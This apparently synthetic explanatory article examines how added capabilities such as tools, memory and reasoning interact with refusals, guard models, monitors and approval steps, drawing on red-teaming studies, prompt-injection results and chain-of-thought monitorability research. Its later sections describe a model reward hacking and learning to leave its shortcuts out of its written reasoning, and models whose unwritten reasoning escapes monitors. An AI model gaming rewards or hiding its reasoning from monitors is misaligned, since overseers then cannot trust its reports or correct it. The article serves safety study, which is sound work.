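# How new capabilities interact with safety mechanisms in deployed AI systems

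## What is a feature interaction, and where can one arise in an AI system?

In software engineering, a feature interaction occurs when the presence of one feature changes how another behaves. The idea comes from telephony, where engineers have recognised it as an important problem since the early 1980s, according to *About Feature Interaction*. It now matters for AI because companies keep adding capabilities such as tools, memory and reasoning to their products, and an addition may change how an existing safeguard works. This can happen even when every part works correctly and nobody is attacking the system.

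*Feature interaction* (Calder, Kolberg and colleagues, 2002), a review of the telephone research, uses call waiting and call forwarding when busy as examples. Call waiting tells a person who is already on the phone that a second call has come in. Call forwarding when busy sends that second call to another number. Each feature works well on a line that lacks the other, but they conflict when a subscriber has both and a new call arrives while they are talking. If the exchange forwards the call, call waiting fails, and if it signals the call, forwarding fails.

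In the subtler example, person A has a screening feature that blocks outgoing calls to certain numbers, including person C's. Person B has calls forwarded to C when B's line is busy. If A calls B while B is busy, the network connects A to C, which A's screening was meant to prevent. If the network does not forward the call, B's forwarding feature fails instead. Calder and colleagues consider such cases very hard to detect, partly because the features act at different stages of a call and in different places in the network.

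A *feature*, in their review, is a component of functionality that developers add to a core body of software. They usually add features one at a time, and different developers often build and test them in isolation. Interactions are "behavioural modifications" that appear when several features run together. Zave (1999), in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, writes such a system as B + F1 + F2 + F3, a base plus its features, and says that nobody writes the interactions down because they are implicit in combining the features. Au and Atlee (1997), in *Evaluation of a State-Based Model of Feature Interactions*, use the most practical definition, which can be checked by experiment. Features f and g interact if f behaves differently depending on whether g is present.

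Under these definitions, an interaction is not necessarily a fault. Calder and colleagues say that some interactions may be benign. Au and Atlee go further, arguing that features interact by definition because the purpose of a feature is to modify what exists, and that the developer's job is to confirm the intended interactions as well as find the others. Zave complains that most of the literature assumes all interactions are bad. One of her counterexamples is a physician who phones patients from home. An identification feature shows the patient the physician's professional number, and when the patient calls back later, a second feature finds the physician wherever he is. Together, the two features do something useful that neither does alone. Zave concedes that the line between good and bad interactions is often subjective. Someone therefore has to decide what the system should do before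 anyone can call an interaction a failure.

Software that learns from data makes that decision harder to write down. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) applies the telephone problem to machine learning and describes a common pattern in which developers split a system into components, build and test them separately, and then see unexpected behaviour when they combine them. In 2025, OpenAI suspected that several changes to its GPT-4o model, each promising by itself, had together made it flatter its users. Such behaviour usually results from a weak specification that did not anticipate the combination, but a language model has no full specification to begin with.

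*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to AI agents, meaning models that plan and take actions in other software. Its example is a calendar assistant with tools to list events, change events and send emails. A user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting. The assistant offers to move the meeting, the user agrees, and the assistant mentions the appointment in an email to the user's colleagues. Reading a calendar and sending a notice about a meeting are each harmless alone, but the leak requires both. The user approved the new meeting time, but not the wording of the email, which caused the harm.

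### The layers of an AI product

A product such as ChatGPT consists of a trained model and the software around it. The model and the product are easy to confuse because companies give them similar names, and one model can serve several products. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. A *safeguard* is anything in or around the model that is meant to keep the system from causing harm. Safeguards differ in what they check and when they act, and most feature interactions in AI products arise from one of these differences.

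The innermost safeguard is the *refusal*. Developers train the model to decline certain requests, and it does so as it writes its answer, based on whatever is in its *context window*, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. No code lists what the model will decline, so developers have to estimate it by testing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with that model, gives scores on difficult requests with the surrounding safeguards left out, so the scores don't show how the whole product behaves.

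The *system prompt* comes next. It is text that the developer places before the conversation. It blocks nothing by itself, so it works only as far as the model follows it on each turn, and only while it remains in the context window. But a developer can change it in minutes, whereas training takes much longer. When Anthropic found that one of its models had become worse at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm, it largely addressed the problem by updating the claude.ai system prompt, and left the training fix to future releases. Developers who use the same model with a different system prompt do not get that update.

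A *guard model* is a separate classifier that labels inputs, outputs or actions as safe or unsafe. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several that work together. A fast classifier checks whether a message touches on biological, chemical or cybersecurity risks, and passes those that do to a slower model that reasons about them and can block the response. For some high-risk uses, other classifiers read the numerical activity inside the main model as it generates text. If the pattern suggests that something harmful is coming, the system stops sending text to the user until a further check confirms or rules this out. These patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train these classifiers afresh for each one. They therefore depend on the main model even though they are separate software.

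An *approval step* holds up an action until a person or a program allows it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, automatically allows a fixed list of tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, and sends most other actions to a guard model. *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a description by an outside writer, says that the guard model receives the pending action and the conversation, without the agent's own text or the results of its tools. This prevents hostile text in a file or web page from swaying the guard directly, but it also keeps out accurate information. For example, if a file listing shows that a folder holds the only copy of someone's work, the guard cannot get that information from the listing. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that risky actions may get through when the user's intention is ambiguous or the system has too little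 information about its surroundings.

Human approval also has weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approved 97% of the permission requests they saw. Anthropic takes this as a sign that review can become a habit, although most of the requests were probably for routine commands, so the figure does not show that users were careless. Some approval steps also depend on another layer. For GPT-5.6's computer use, OpenAI puts the rules on when to ask the user for confirmation in the system message, so the user is asked before the model spends money only if the model reads and follows those rules.

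*Monitors* watch a running system for signs of trouble. The one that OpenAI runs on GPT-6 Astra reads the model's reasoning and actions along with the conversation's inputs and outputs, and it can pause or end a conversation. It does not hold each action back while it checks, so a harmful action can finish before the monitor responds. The same monitor's abilities also depend on how a customer connects. When requests through one of OpenAI's programming interfaces keep no state between them, the monitor still checks them and can trigger an alert, but it cannot join them into one history or pause the conversation automatically.

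### The capabilities that developers add

*Reasoning* lets a model write out intermediate steps before it answers. The model can use this *written reasoning*, also called chain of thought, to consider its rules, and OpenAI says the reasoning helps its models follow those rules. It also gives monitors another text to read.

A *tool call* is a structured command the model uses to make other software do something, such as send an email or query a database. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model with tools can do harm through its actions, while developers have trained and tested refusals overwhelmingly on text. *Retrieval* fetches documents from the web or a company's files and places them in the context window. The model then reads pages that neither the user nor the developer wrote.

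*Persistent memory* carries notes or transcripts from one session into later ones, so a short request may arrive with months of earlier material. When a session grows too long for the context window, *compaction* replaces its history with a shorter summary so that work can continue. The model no longer has access to anything the summary omits, even an instruction the user gave at the start.

Each of these additions can change what a safeguard reads. Zave describes a closely parallel case in telephony. Carol blocks all calls from Alice. Bob forwards his calls to Carol, and his forwarding feature puts his number on the forwarded call because he is responsible for that leg. When Alice calls Bob, Carol's phone rings because the blocking feature checks the caller's number, as it should, and finds Bob's.

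### Weaker safeguards, larger harms and attacks

An AI product can do more damage after it gains a feature even if the feature hasn't weakened any safeguard. For example, an assistant that gains the ability to send emails may refuse harmful requests as reliably as before, but its mistakes now reach people's inboxes instead of staying on a screen as drafts. Developers would then need to limit what the email tool can do. If the feature had weakened the refusals, they would need to improve those instead.

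Testers can tell these apart with a *matched comparison*, in which they run the same request with the feature on and with it off and keep everything else fixed. In an invented example, testers send 100 harmful requests to an assistant, first without an email tool and then with it. A draft email counts as 1 unit of harm and a sent email as 5.

| | Refused | Carried out | Harm of each | Total harm |
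|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email tool off | 90 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Email tool on, refusals unchanged | 90 | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Email tool on, refusals weaker | 75 | 25 | 5 | 125 |

In the middle row, total harm is five times what it was, but the tool and the refusals do not interact. In the bottom row they do, and the size of the interaction is the drop from 90 refusals to 75. Restoring refusals to 90 would reduce the harm only from 125 to 50. Someone who looked only at total harm would see an increase in both rows and could not tell which repair was worth making.

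Both runs use the same requests, so testers can also compare the results request by request. The drop from 90 to 75 might consist of 18 requests that the assistant refused only without the tool and 3 that it refused only with it. The 18 are the ones to read, but some of them may have changed by chance, since language models often give different answers to the same request. An assistant that refused each request with a probability of 90%, independently each time, would on a second run carry out about a tenth of what it had refused on the first, even with no feature added. Careful testers therefore repeat the run with the feature off to measure how much the answers vary by chance.

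Holding everything else fixed is hard. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) come close in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*. They kept the wording of each request the same and added, in order, a system prompt that described the model as an agent, a set of visible tools, and an instruction to use them. They traced a fall in refusals to the visible tools and the instruction, since the system prompt alone had no consistent effect. But their scoring method also changed, because they used a guard model to score the chat answers and a check for particular tool calls to score the rest. Gupta and colleagues adapted the wording of their requests to each setting, so their comparison mixes the effect of having tools with the effect of mentioning them.

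A deliberate attack differs from a feature interaction because somebody chooses the input to defeat a safeguard. One example is *prompt injection*, which hides instructions in material the system reads so that the model may mistake them for its user's. New features can make such attacks possible, since a model that never opens web pages can't follow instructions hidden in them. But the examples of the calendar assistant and the three telephone subscribers involved no attacker. To separate the effects of tools and pressure, Gupta and colleagues ran each request in three forms: in plain chat, with tools and ordinary wording, and with tools and wording meant to pressure the model. Comparing the first two forms estimates the effect of the tools, and comparing the last two estimates what the pressure adds.

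Each matched comparison tests one feature in one *configuration*, meaning one setting of all the product's features and safeguards. A product with ten on-off switches has 1,024 configurations, and an effect that appears with memory off may vanish or double with memory on. Telephone engineers faced the same growth in numbers, and Calder and colleagues concluded that neither manual inspection nor simple testing could keep up with it. Software testers partly address the problem with a *covering array*, a small set of configurations that includes every combination of settings for any two switches at least once. They also repeat *regression tests* after every change to check that what worked before still works. Both methods require someone to decide first which behaviour to check.

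## Does switching on reasoning make a model safer?

In tests, switching on reasoning made some models safer and others less safe. Developers often expect it to help because a model that thinks before it answers has a chance to notice that a request is harmful. With reasoning on, however, several openly released models gave more unsafe answers to harmful requests, while OpenAI's gpt-oss models gave fewer. Resistance to prompt injection also rises or falls depending on the model and the kind of work.

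Some models let users switch reasoning on and off. Switching doesn't change the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so testers can compare the same model with and without reasoning. Comparing a model before and after reasoning training also measures the effect of changing the weights, which may weaken refusals even when reasoning is off.

### The same model with reasoning on and off

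In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models, with reasoning switched on and off. They sent models of four sizes 1,636 harmful requests from two public test sets, AILuminate and SORRY-Bench. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then labelled each final answer safe or unsafe.

| Model size (parameters) | Unsafe answers, reasoning off | Unsafe answers, reasoning on | Paired difference, in points (95% interval) |
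|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 47.1% | 52.8% | +6.2 (3.9 to 8.4) |
| 1.7 billion | 31.7% | 40.8% | +9.2 (7.1 to 11.4) |
| 4 billion | 16.4% | 18.9% | +3.2 (1.5 to 4.9) |
| 8 billion | 18.3% | 20.0% | +1.7 (0.1 to 3.4) |

The last column covers only requests that the model answered in both modes, so it differs slightly from a plain subtraction. To check whether chance could explain the differences, the researchers used McNemar's test, which uses only requests whose label changed. If reasoning made no difference, about as many should change from safe to unsafe as from unsafe to safe. For the three smaller models, the imbalance was too large to put down to chance (p < 0.001). For the largest, it was borderline (p = 0.0535, against the usual cut-off of 0.05), with a net change of about 28 requests out of 1,626.

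Each model answered each request only once per mode, so some of the changes are noise. When Latif and colleagues ran a different model twice at identical settings, its unsafe rate differed by 0.9 points on one test set and 0.6 on the other. An effect of 1.7 points is not much larger than those differences.

The choice of judge made a bigger difference. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the guard model Llama Guard 2 labelled 3.6% of responses on AILuminate unsafe with reasoning off and 9.1% with it on. With SORRY-Bench's own judge, which classifies responses by whether they fulfil the request, the rates on that test set were 37.1% and 58.6%. All three judges found more unsafe responses with reasoning on at every model size, so it is much better established that the unsafe rate rises than by how much. No people checked the labels, and much larger models may behave differently.

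A model can also write something harmful in its reasoning and then refuse in its answer. When Latif and colleagues counted a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the answer was, the increases grew to between 5.2 and 13.4 points and were clearly significant at all four sizes. Whether the reasoning should count depends on whether users can see it. Anyone who runs an open model can read its reasoning, but companies that sell access to a model usually hide it.

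Counting unsafe reasoning as well as unsafe answers accounts for much of the gap in another large comparison. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, tested models that have both modes and found that they tended to be less safe with reasoning on when nobody added an attack to the reasoning. Across the four models with detailed results on SORRY-Bench, the average unsafe rate was 9.3% with reasoning off and 16.3% with it on, but only 10.8% with it on when judging the answers alone. Qwen3-32B's rate tripled from 7.0% to 21.9% with the reasoning counted, and nearly doubled to 13.3% for answers alone. GLM-4.5-Air's rate instead fell from 14.9% to 12.3%, or to 9.1% for answers alone. Their version of SORRY-Bench included requests reworded to get past refusals, so these figures do not describe ordinary requests only.

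### Before and after reasoning training

The effect of reasoning training is harder to isolate, because developers rarely change only one thing. The developers of OLMo 3, a fully documented open model, trained two branches from the same 7-billion-parameter base, one for ordinary chat and one for reasoning. Latif and colleagues found that the finished reasoning model gave unsafe answers to 7.6% of SORRY-Bench requests, against 3.9% for the chat model. On AILuminate the rates were 15.3% and 9.8%. Both models were far safer than the base, which gave unsafe answers to more than a third of the requests in each set. The two branches also differed in their training data and goals, so the gap between them may have other causes.

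Results from five more OLMo 3 versions suggest that safety depends heavily on what the training rewards. Their developers trained them on different kinds of task using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. On SORRY-Bench, the version trained to follow instructions gave unsafe answers 10.3% of the time, compared with 35.1% for the one trained on mathematics and 55.7% for the one trained on general tasks.

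VibeThinker-3B allows a more direct before-and-after comparison because its developers built it from Qwen2.5-3B. On 200 harmful requests, with eight answers to each, the unsafe rate was 12.3% for Qwen2.5-3B and 16.6% for VibeThinker-3B. Latif and colleagues then trained VibeThinker-3B further on 30 requests, half of them harmful, rewarding it for refusing the harmful ones and helping with the others. Its unsafe rate fell to 10.4%, while its score on 200 mathematics problems fell only from 93.0% to 92.5%. This suggests that developers can restore lost refusals without losing the reasoning ability. But the result comes from a single training run, and the same judge model supplied both the training rewards and the final scores.

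Another way to teach reasoning is *distillation*, in which developers train a smaller model on text that a larger one wrote. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, did this with the output of its reasoning model R1. Li and colleagues conclude that such distillation generally weakens safety, whether or not the resulting model reasons before it answers. But the figures they cite come from tests with deliberate attacks, so they don't measure the loss in ordinary use. Also, some of the models DeepSeek started from had no chat training, so they probably refused few requests even before distillation.

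Latif and colleagues tested one distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, without any attack. It gave unsafe answers to 55.2% of the AILuminate requests and 58.2% of those in SORRY-Bench, compared with 10.8% and 5.7% for an ordinary Qwen chat model of the same size. They did not test the model that DeepSeek built the distilled version from, so these figures don't show how much of the gap distillation caused.

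### Where reasoning helps

Most of the requests in these tests state their harmful purpose openly, so a model needs little thought to recognise it. Reasoning might help more when the purpose is hard to see. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) gave models long documents from which they had to work out the actual request. One of the models, gpt-oss-120b, has adjustable reasoning effort. With documents of about 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), 12% of its responses were safe at low effort, 40% at medium and 63% at high. With no surrounding document, the shares were 72%, 91% and 92%. Reasoning therefore helped more with the long documents, where the model had more to work out. These figures are generous because a response counted as unsafe only if it completely fulfilled the harmful request.

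The effect of reasoning is less clear in commercial models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes 112 harmful computer tasks that the company ran both with and without "extended thinking", its name for reasoning. But it gives only a combined refusal rate of 88.3%, which could hide a difference between the two modes.

A model can also improve its score on harmful requests by refusing more requests of every kind. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, therefore tested four open models on both harmful and harmless requests. They collected 32 answers to each request with reasoning on and 32 with it off, and recorded whether most were refusals. The outcome was the same in both modes for 70% to 97% of requests. Where it differed, reasoning mostly turned refusals into answers in Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning, which meant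 more harmful answers but fewer needless refusals. In gpt-oss-20b, reasoning mostly turned answers into refusals for both kinds of request.

None of the four models got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Reasoning seems to have changed their overall willingness to answer more than their ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Part of the gain that Fu and colleagues measured in the larger gpt-oss model may also come from general caution.

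### How early a model settles on refusing

Ri and colleagues also looked for the point at which the outcome becomes predictable. A language model represents each token internally as a long list of numbers. The researchers trained a *probe*, a simple classifier, to predict whether the model would eventually refuse, using only the list for the first token of its reasoning. Given two new requests, one that the model went on to refuse and one that it answered, the probe ranked them correctly 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. A similar classifier given only the word itself did little better than guessing, so the predictive information was in the model's internal state. It appeared there mostly as the model finished reading the request.

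Being able to predict an outcome doesn't prove that the reasoning has no effect on it. For a plainly harmful request, an early decision may also be the right one. So the researchers ran a more direct test. They cut off each piece of reasoning after its first fifth and had the model write eight final answers from that fragment. The eight usually agreed on whether to refuse. All four models scored below 0.2 on a measure of disagreement where coin flips would score 0.875.

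Between 15% and 34% of the written reasoning texts changed direction at least once, for example from leaning towards refusal to leaning towards helping. Yet 71% to 92% of those changes had no detectable effect on the final answer. This matters for oversight that relies on reading the reasoning. Ri and colleagues conclude that the models mostly follow a direction set early on, even when they appear to deliberate.

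This is good evidence for these four models, all of moderate size, on requests whose purpose is fairly clear. It fits less well with the results on long documents, where more reasoning changed the outcome for many requests. A model has to work out the purpose of a request before it can decide to refuse that purpose. The probe's accuracy, averaged across refusals and answers, was 76% to 88%, so the outcome may still have been undecided for some requests.

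### Reminders inserted into the reasoning

If the start of the reasoning largely determines the outcome, a correction should work best when it comes early. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) tests one such correction, SafeThink, on six open models that handle images and text. A separate model scores each step of the reasoning for safety. If the score falls below a threshold, SafeThink discards the step, inserts the phrase "Wait, think safely", and lets the model continue from there.

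On test sets of deliberate attacks, the share that succeeded fell from 63.3% to 5.7% in one model and, on a different test set, from 69.1% to 5.7% in another. Intervening in the first one to three steps was usually enough, as we would expect if the early-decision account is right. A score on visual mathematics problems hardly changed, from 65.2% to 65.0%, but it doesn't measure whether a model now refuses harmless questions about sensitive subjects. Ghosal and colleagues also chose the phrase using examples from the same four test sets on which they reported results, so the gains may be somewhat smaller elsewhere.

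SafeRemind, which Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026) present in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, doesn't need a second model. It measures the model's uncertainty about its next token at the end of each line of reasoning. Kim and colleagues noticed that models tended to generate text questioning whether a request was safe just after moments of unusually low uncertainty, which they interpret as the model committing to a course. When uncertainty drops below a set level, SafeRemind inserts a ready-made sentence that prompts the model to consider whether the request is harmful. By default, it does this at most once.

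On one test set of harmful requests, SafeRemind raised a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's share of safe responses from 45.0% to 90.5%. It also raised the model's refusals of harmless requests from 4.4% to 19.2%. For example, the model now tended to avoid saying what kind of drug crack is. The timing of the reminder did help, because inserting it into the reasoning every time raised needless refusals to 31.6% and lowered the model's mathematics score from 88.4% to 79.6%, compared with 86.2% under SafeRemind.

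Ri and colleagues tried SafeRemind on their own four models with harder harmful requests, and the bargain looked worse.

| Model | Harmful requests answered, without and with SafeRemind | Harmless requests refused, without and with SafeRemind |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9%, 80.8% | 6.0%, 11.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6%, 32.5% | 21.2%, 44.9% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3%, 33.3% | 38.5%, 70.4% |
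| gpt-oss-20b | 26.5%, 21.3% | 44.9%, 49.2% |

Phi-4-Reasoning's refusal rate rose by 14 percentage points on harmful requests and by 32 points on harmless ones. The reminders also didn't make the models deliberate more. In Olmo-3-7B-Think, the average number of changes of direction per reasoning trace fell from 1.43 to 0.30. The inserted reminders seem to work mainly by giving the model a cautious opening to complete. This doesn't amount to better judgement, though it may suit a product where a harmful answer is much worse than a needless refusal.

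### Prompt injection with reasoning on and off

Prompt injection tests a different safeguard, because the model has to ignore an attacker's hidden instructions while it carries out a harmless request. The Opus 4.6 system card compares three Claude models with reasoning on and off as they write code, operate a computer through its screen, and use a web browser. It also shows the effect of extra safeguards, mainly classifiers that look for injected instructions and warn the model. The table gives the percentage of individual attack attempts that succeeded, so lower is better.

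| Work | Model | No extra safeguards, reasoning on | No extra safeguards, reasoning off | Extra safeguards, reasoning on | Extra safeguards, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Opus 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Coding | Opus 4.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Coding | Sonnet 4.5 | 18.3 | 31.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Computer use | Opus 4.6 | 17.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| Computer use | Opus 4.5 | 28.0 | 35.4 | 17.3 | 18.8 |
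| Computer use | Sonnet 4.5 | 41.8 | 19.0 | 25.2 | 12.8 |
| Browser | Opus 4.6 | 0.29 | 0.49 | not given | 0.08 |
| Browser | Opus 4.5 | 6.40 | 5.06 | not given | 0.40 |
| Browser | Sonnet 4.5 | 20.45 | 16.23 | not given | 0.46 |

The effect of reasoning can vary within one model, depending on the kind of work. Reasoning cut the rate of successful attacks on Sonnet 4.5 from 31.6% to 18.3% in coding but raised it from 19.0% to 41.8% in computer use. In the browser, reasoning made Opus 4.6 slightly more resistant and the two older models less resistant. A developer who tested Sonnet 4.5 only on coding would have wrongly concluded that reasoning also made it safer in computer use and in the browser.

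In coding, the extra safeguards nearly eliminated the difference that reasoning made to Sonnet 4.5's attack success rate. In computer use, they lowered the rate both with and without reasoning, but attacks still succeeded about twice as often with reasoning on. For the browser, Anthropic gives results with the safeguards only for reasoning off, so the rate with both on is unknown.

Real attackers can try more than once, and their success rate is much higher when they do. For coding and computer use, Anthropic also measured the share of attack goals achieved at least once in 200 attempts. For Opus 4.6 in computer use without extra safeguards, that share was 78.6% with reasoning on and 85.7% with it off. All the percentages in that part of the table are multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that there were only 14 goals and that the two modes differed by one goal.

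The browser test had 389 scenarios with ten attempts in each, so its results by scenario are more precise. For Opus 4.6, at least one attack succeeded in 2.1% of scenarios with reasoning on (about 8) and 2.8% with it off (about 11). For Opus 4.5, the shares were 18.8% with reasoning on and 16.2% with it off, roughly three times its rates per attempt. Rates per scenario and rates per attempt are not comparable, even within the same test.

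In one test, Opus 4.6 was easier to attack with reasoning on. The security company Gray Swan ran attacks in 19 tool-use scenarios and estimated an attacker's chance of succeeding within 100 attempts at 14.8% with reasoning off and 21.7% with it on. According to Anthropic, reasoning had made its earlier models more resistant, and none of its other prompt injection tests showed this reversal in Opus 4.6. Anthropic could not investigate the cause because it had no access to the scenarios or the model's responses, but it does not regard the result as evidence of a systematic problem. However, its own tables show similar reversals in older models.

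Later Claude models resist these attacks far better, so reasoning has less room to make a difference. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that attacks in computer use succeeded in 0.43% of attempts with reasoning and 0.39% without. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 resists attacks better than Opus 4.8 in coding, computer use and browsing. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and the success rate within 15 attempts in a Gray Swan test fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. These Opus 5 figures do not separate results with reasoning from results without it.

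A near-zero attack success rate also depends on how strong the attacks are. In an earlier version of the computer-use test, no attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded with reasoning on, while attackers achieved 28.6% of their goals within 200 attempts with it off. Gray Swan then supplied a stronger attacker, and the rates rose to 78.6% with reasoning on and 85.7% with it off.

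## Can monitors still rely on a model's written reasoning when its training changes?

Monitors can still learn a lot from a model's written reasoning, but changes in training can make that reasoning less informative without making the model behave better. In one training run at Google, a misplaced penalty for cheating led a model to mention its cheating less, while signs of cheating became more common. Broader changes in how companies build models can also make written reasoning less informative. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out the steps, and they are better at leaving things out of their reasoning when told to.

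### What written reasoning tells a monitor

An agent's actions often have more than one explanation. A programming agent that deletes a failing test may have found that the test was out of date, or it may have removed the test so that its own faulty code would pass. The action looks the same either way, but the reasoning before it may show which explanation is right. Developers therefore often have one AI model review both the actions and the reasoning of another, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models before their release. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* as the degree to which we can tell from the available evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

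In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much reading a model's reasoning helps a monitor. In one type of test, researchers change a request, for example by adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change affected the answer. In practical settings, monitors that read the reasoning did better than monitors that saw only actions, and longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. The researchers found that the leading models of the time were generally but not perfectly monitorable.

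A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning assumes that everything that matters to the model's decision appears there. This is almost guaranteed when a task is so hard that the model can't reach the answer without writing out intermediate steps. On an easier task, the model may write out its reasons only because it tends to, and further training can change that tendency. The assumption can also fail without such a change. The four models Ri and colleagues tested had usually settled on whether to refuse before writing most of their reasoning.

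Researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, AISI and other organisations warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that a model's written reasoning may be a fragile source of evidence. They recommended using it alongside other safeguards and asked developers to consider how their decisions might affect it.

### Google's accidental penalty

In reinforcement learning, a model sometimes earns its reward through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task, which is known as *reward hacking*. A typical example is a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers without solving the problem. Developers try to penalise such shortcuts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning.

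If training penalizes a model for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. If it just stops mentioning them, it keeps whatever reward the shortcuts bring, so training can reinforce leaving shortcuts out of the reasoning more than it reinforces taking fewer of them.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports the results in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and was not part of any production model, so Argon itself was not trained with this mistake. During training, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent, while features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of its reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

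The 61% measures only how often certain terms appeared, not how often the model cheated. The last two percentages are shares of the hacks, not of all the model's solutions. For example, if the model took 100 shortcuts in a batch of tasks at the start of training, and the number of shortcuts grew by the same 26% as the signs of them, the total would rise to 126.

| | Start of training | End of training | Change |
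|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 | up 26% |
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 | down 10% |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 | about four times as many |
| Hacking-related terms (start = 100) | 100 | 39 | down 61% |

A monitor that searched for suspicious terms would have raised fewer than half as many alarms at the end as at the start. A more careful monitor that flagged every shortcut the model mentioned would have raised about a tenth fewer. Both declines would have looked like progress, even though the model was taking more shortcuts and a monitor reading its reasoning would have missed four times as many. The signs measure shortcuts only indirectly, so the true number may not have grown by exactly 26%. But even if it had stayed the same, the monitor would have missed more than three times as many.

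To calculate the share of shortcuts that a model's reasoning doesn't mention, developers need evidence from outside the reasoning, such as features of the finished solutions. Without it, they can't tell whether a model has stopped taking shortcuts or has only stopped mentioning them.

Google also looked at a comparable run with the model's thoughts hidden, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions, but weaker evidence that it caused the rise in shortcuts, because a model can discover more shortcuts during training even if nobody penalises its reasoning.

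The accident was an interaction between two sensible safeguards. A penalty for cheating removed some of the evidence needed by a monitor that reads the model's reasoning. Google cites the case as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

OpenAI disclosed a similar mistake with less visible consequences. It had accidentally graded the reasoning in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and several Instant and mini models. OpenAI found no clear reduction in monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined OpenAI's evidence. The reviewer judged that OpenAI's investigation removed 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have raised about deploying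 those models.

Grading the reasoning therefore doesn't always do measurable damage. The harm probably depends on how much of the reward comes from that grade and on whether the grader penalises the statements a monitor looks for, as it did at Google. OpenAI still expects that enough of this pressure would reduce monitorability, and it aims to avoid grading reasoning.

### Reasoning that a model does not write down

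Developers can avoid grading a model's reasoning more easily than they can avoid making models more capable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang, Low and colleagues, examines how several stages of development affect monitorability. The researchers measured it indirectly, by testing how well a model can solve problems without written reasoning and how well it can control what its reasoning contains.

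Unwritten reasoning improved as the base model's *perplexity* fell. A base model has been trained to predict text but not yet trained further as an assistant, and perplexity measures how uncertain it is about the next token. Lowering perplexity is one of the main aims of this early training, called pretraining, so ordinary pretraining may also weaken a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning, even if the company leaves the monitor unchanged.

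draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathered further evidence of a strong correlation between the two and urged all the leading companies to publish their own figures. A correlation across models can't show how much of the effect comes from better prediction itself, since successive models differ in many ways.

Wang and colleagues also found that some changes to a model's architecture improve its unwritten reasoning. One possible example is the looped transformer, which passes its internal results through the same layers several times so that it can do more computation before writing the next token. According to a press report that draganover cites, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses this design.

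Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems in AISI's December tests that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The best earlier model that AISI had tested could solve only problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

Before Astra, a monitor would likely see at least some working for any problem much harder than the 6-minute kind. With Astra, this is true only for considerably harder problems, at least in mathematics. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out when allowed to, and skill at competition problems may not carry over to planning something harmful. But OpenAI's system card for Astra reports lower monitorability than in earlier models on the company's standard tests, and OpenAI's monitor for Astra relies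 partly on the model's written reasoning.

### Control over what the reasoning contains

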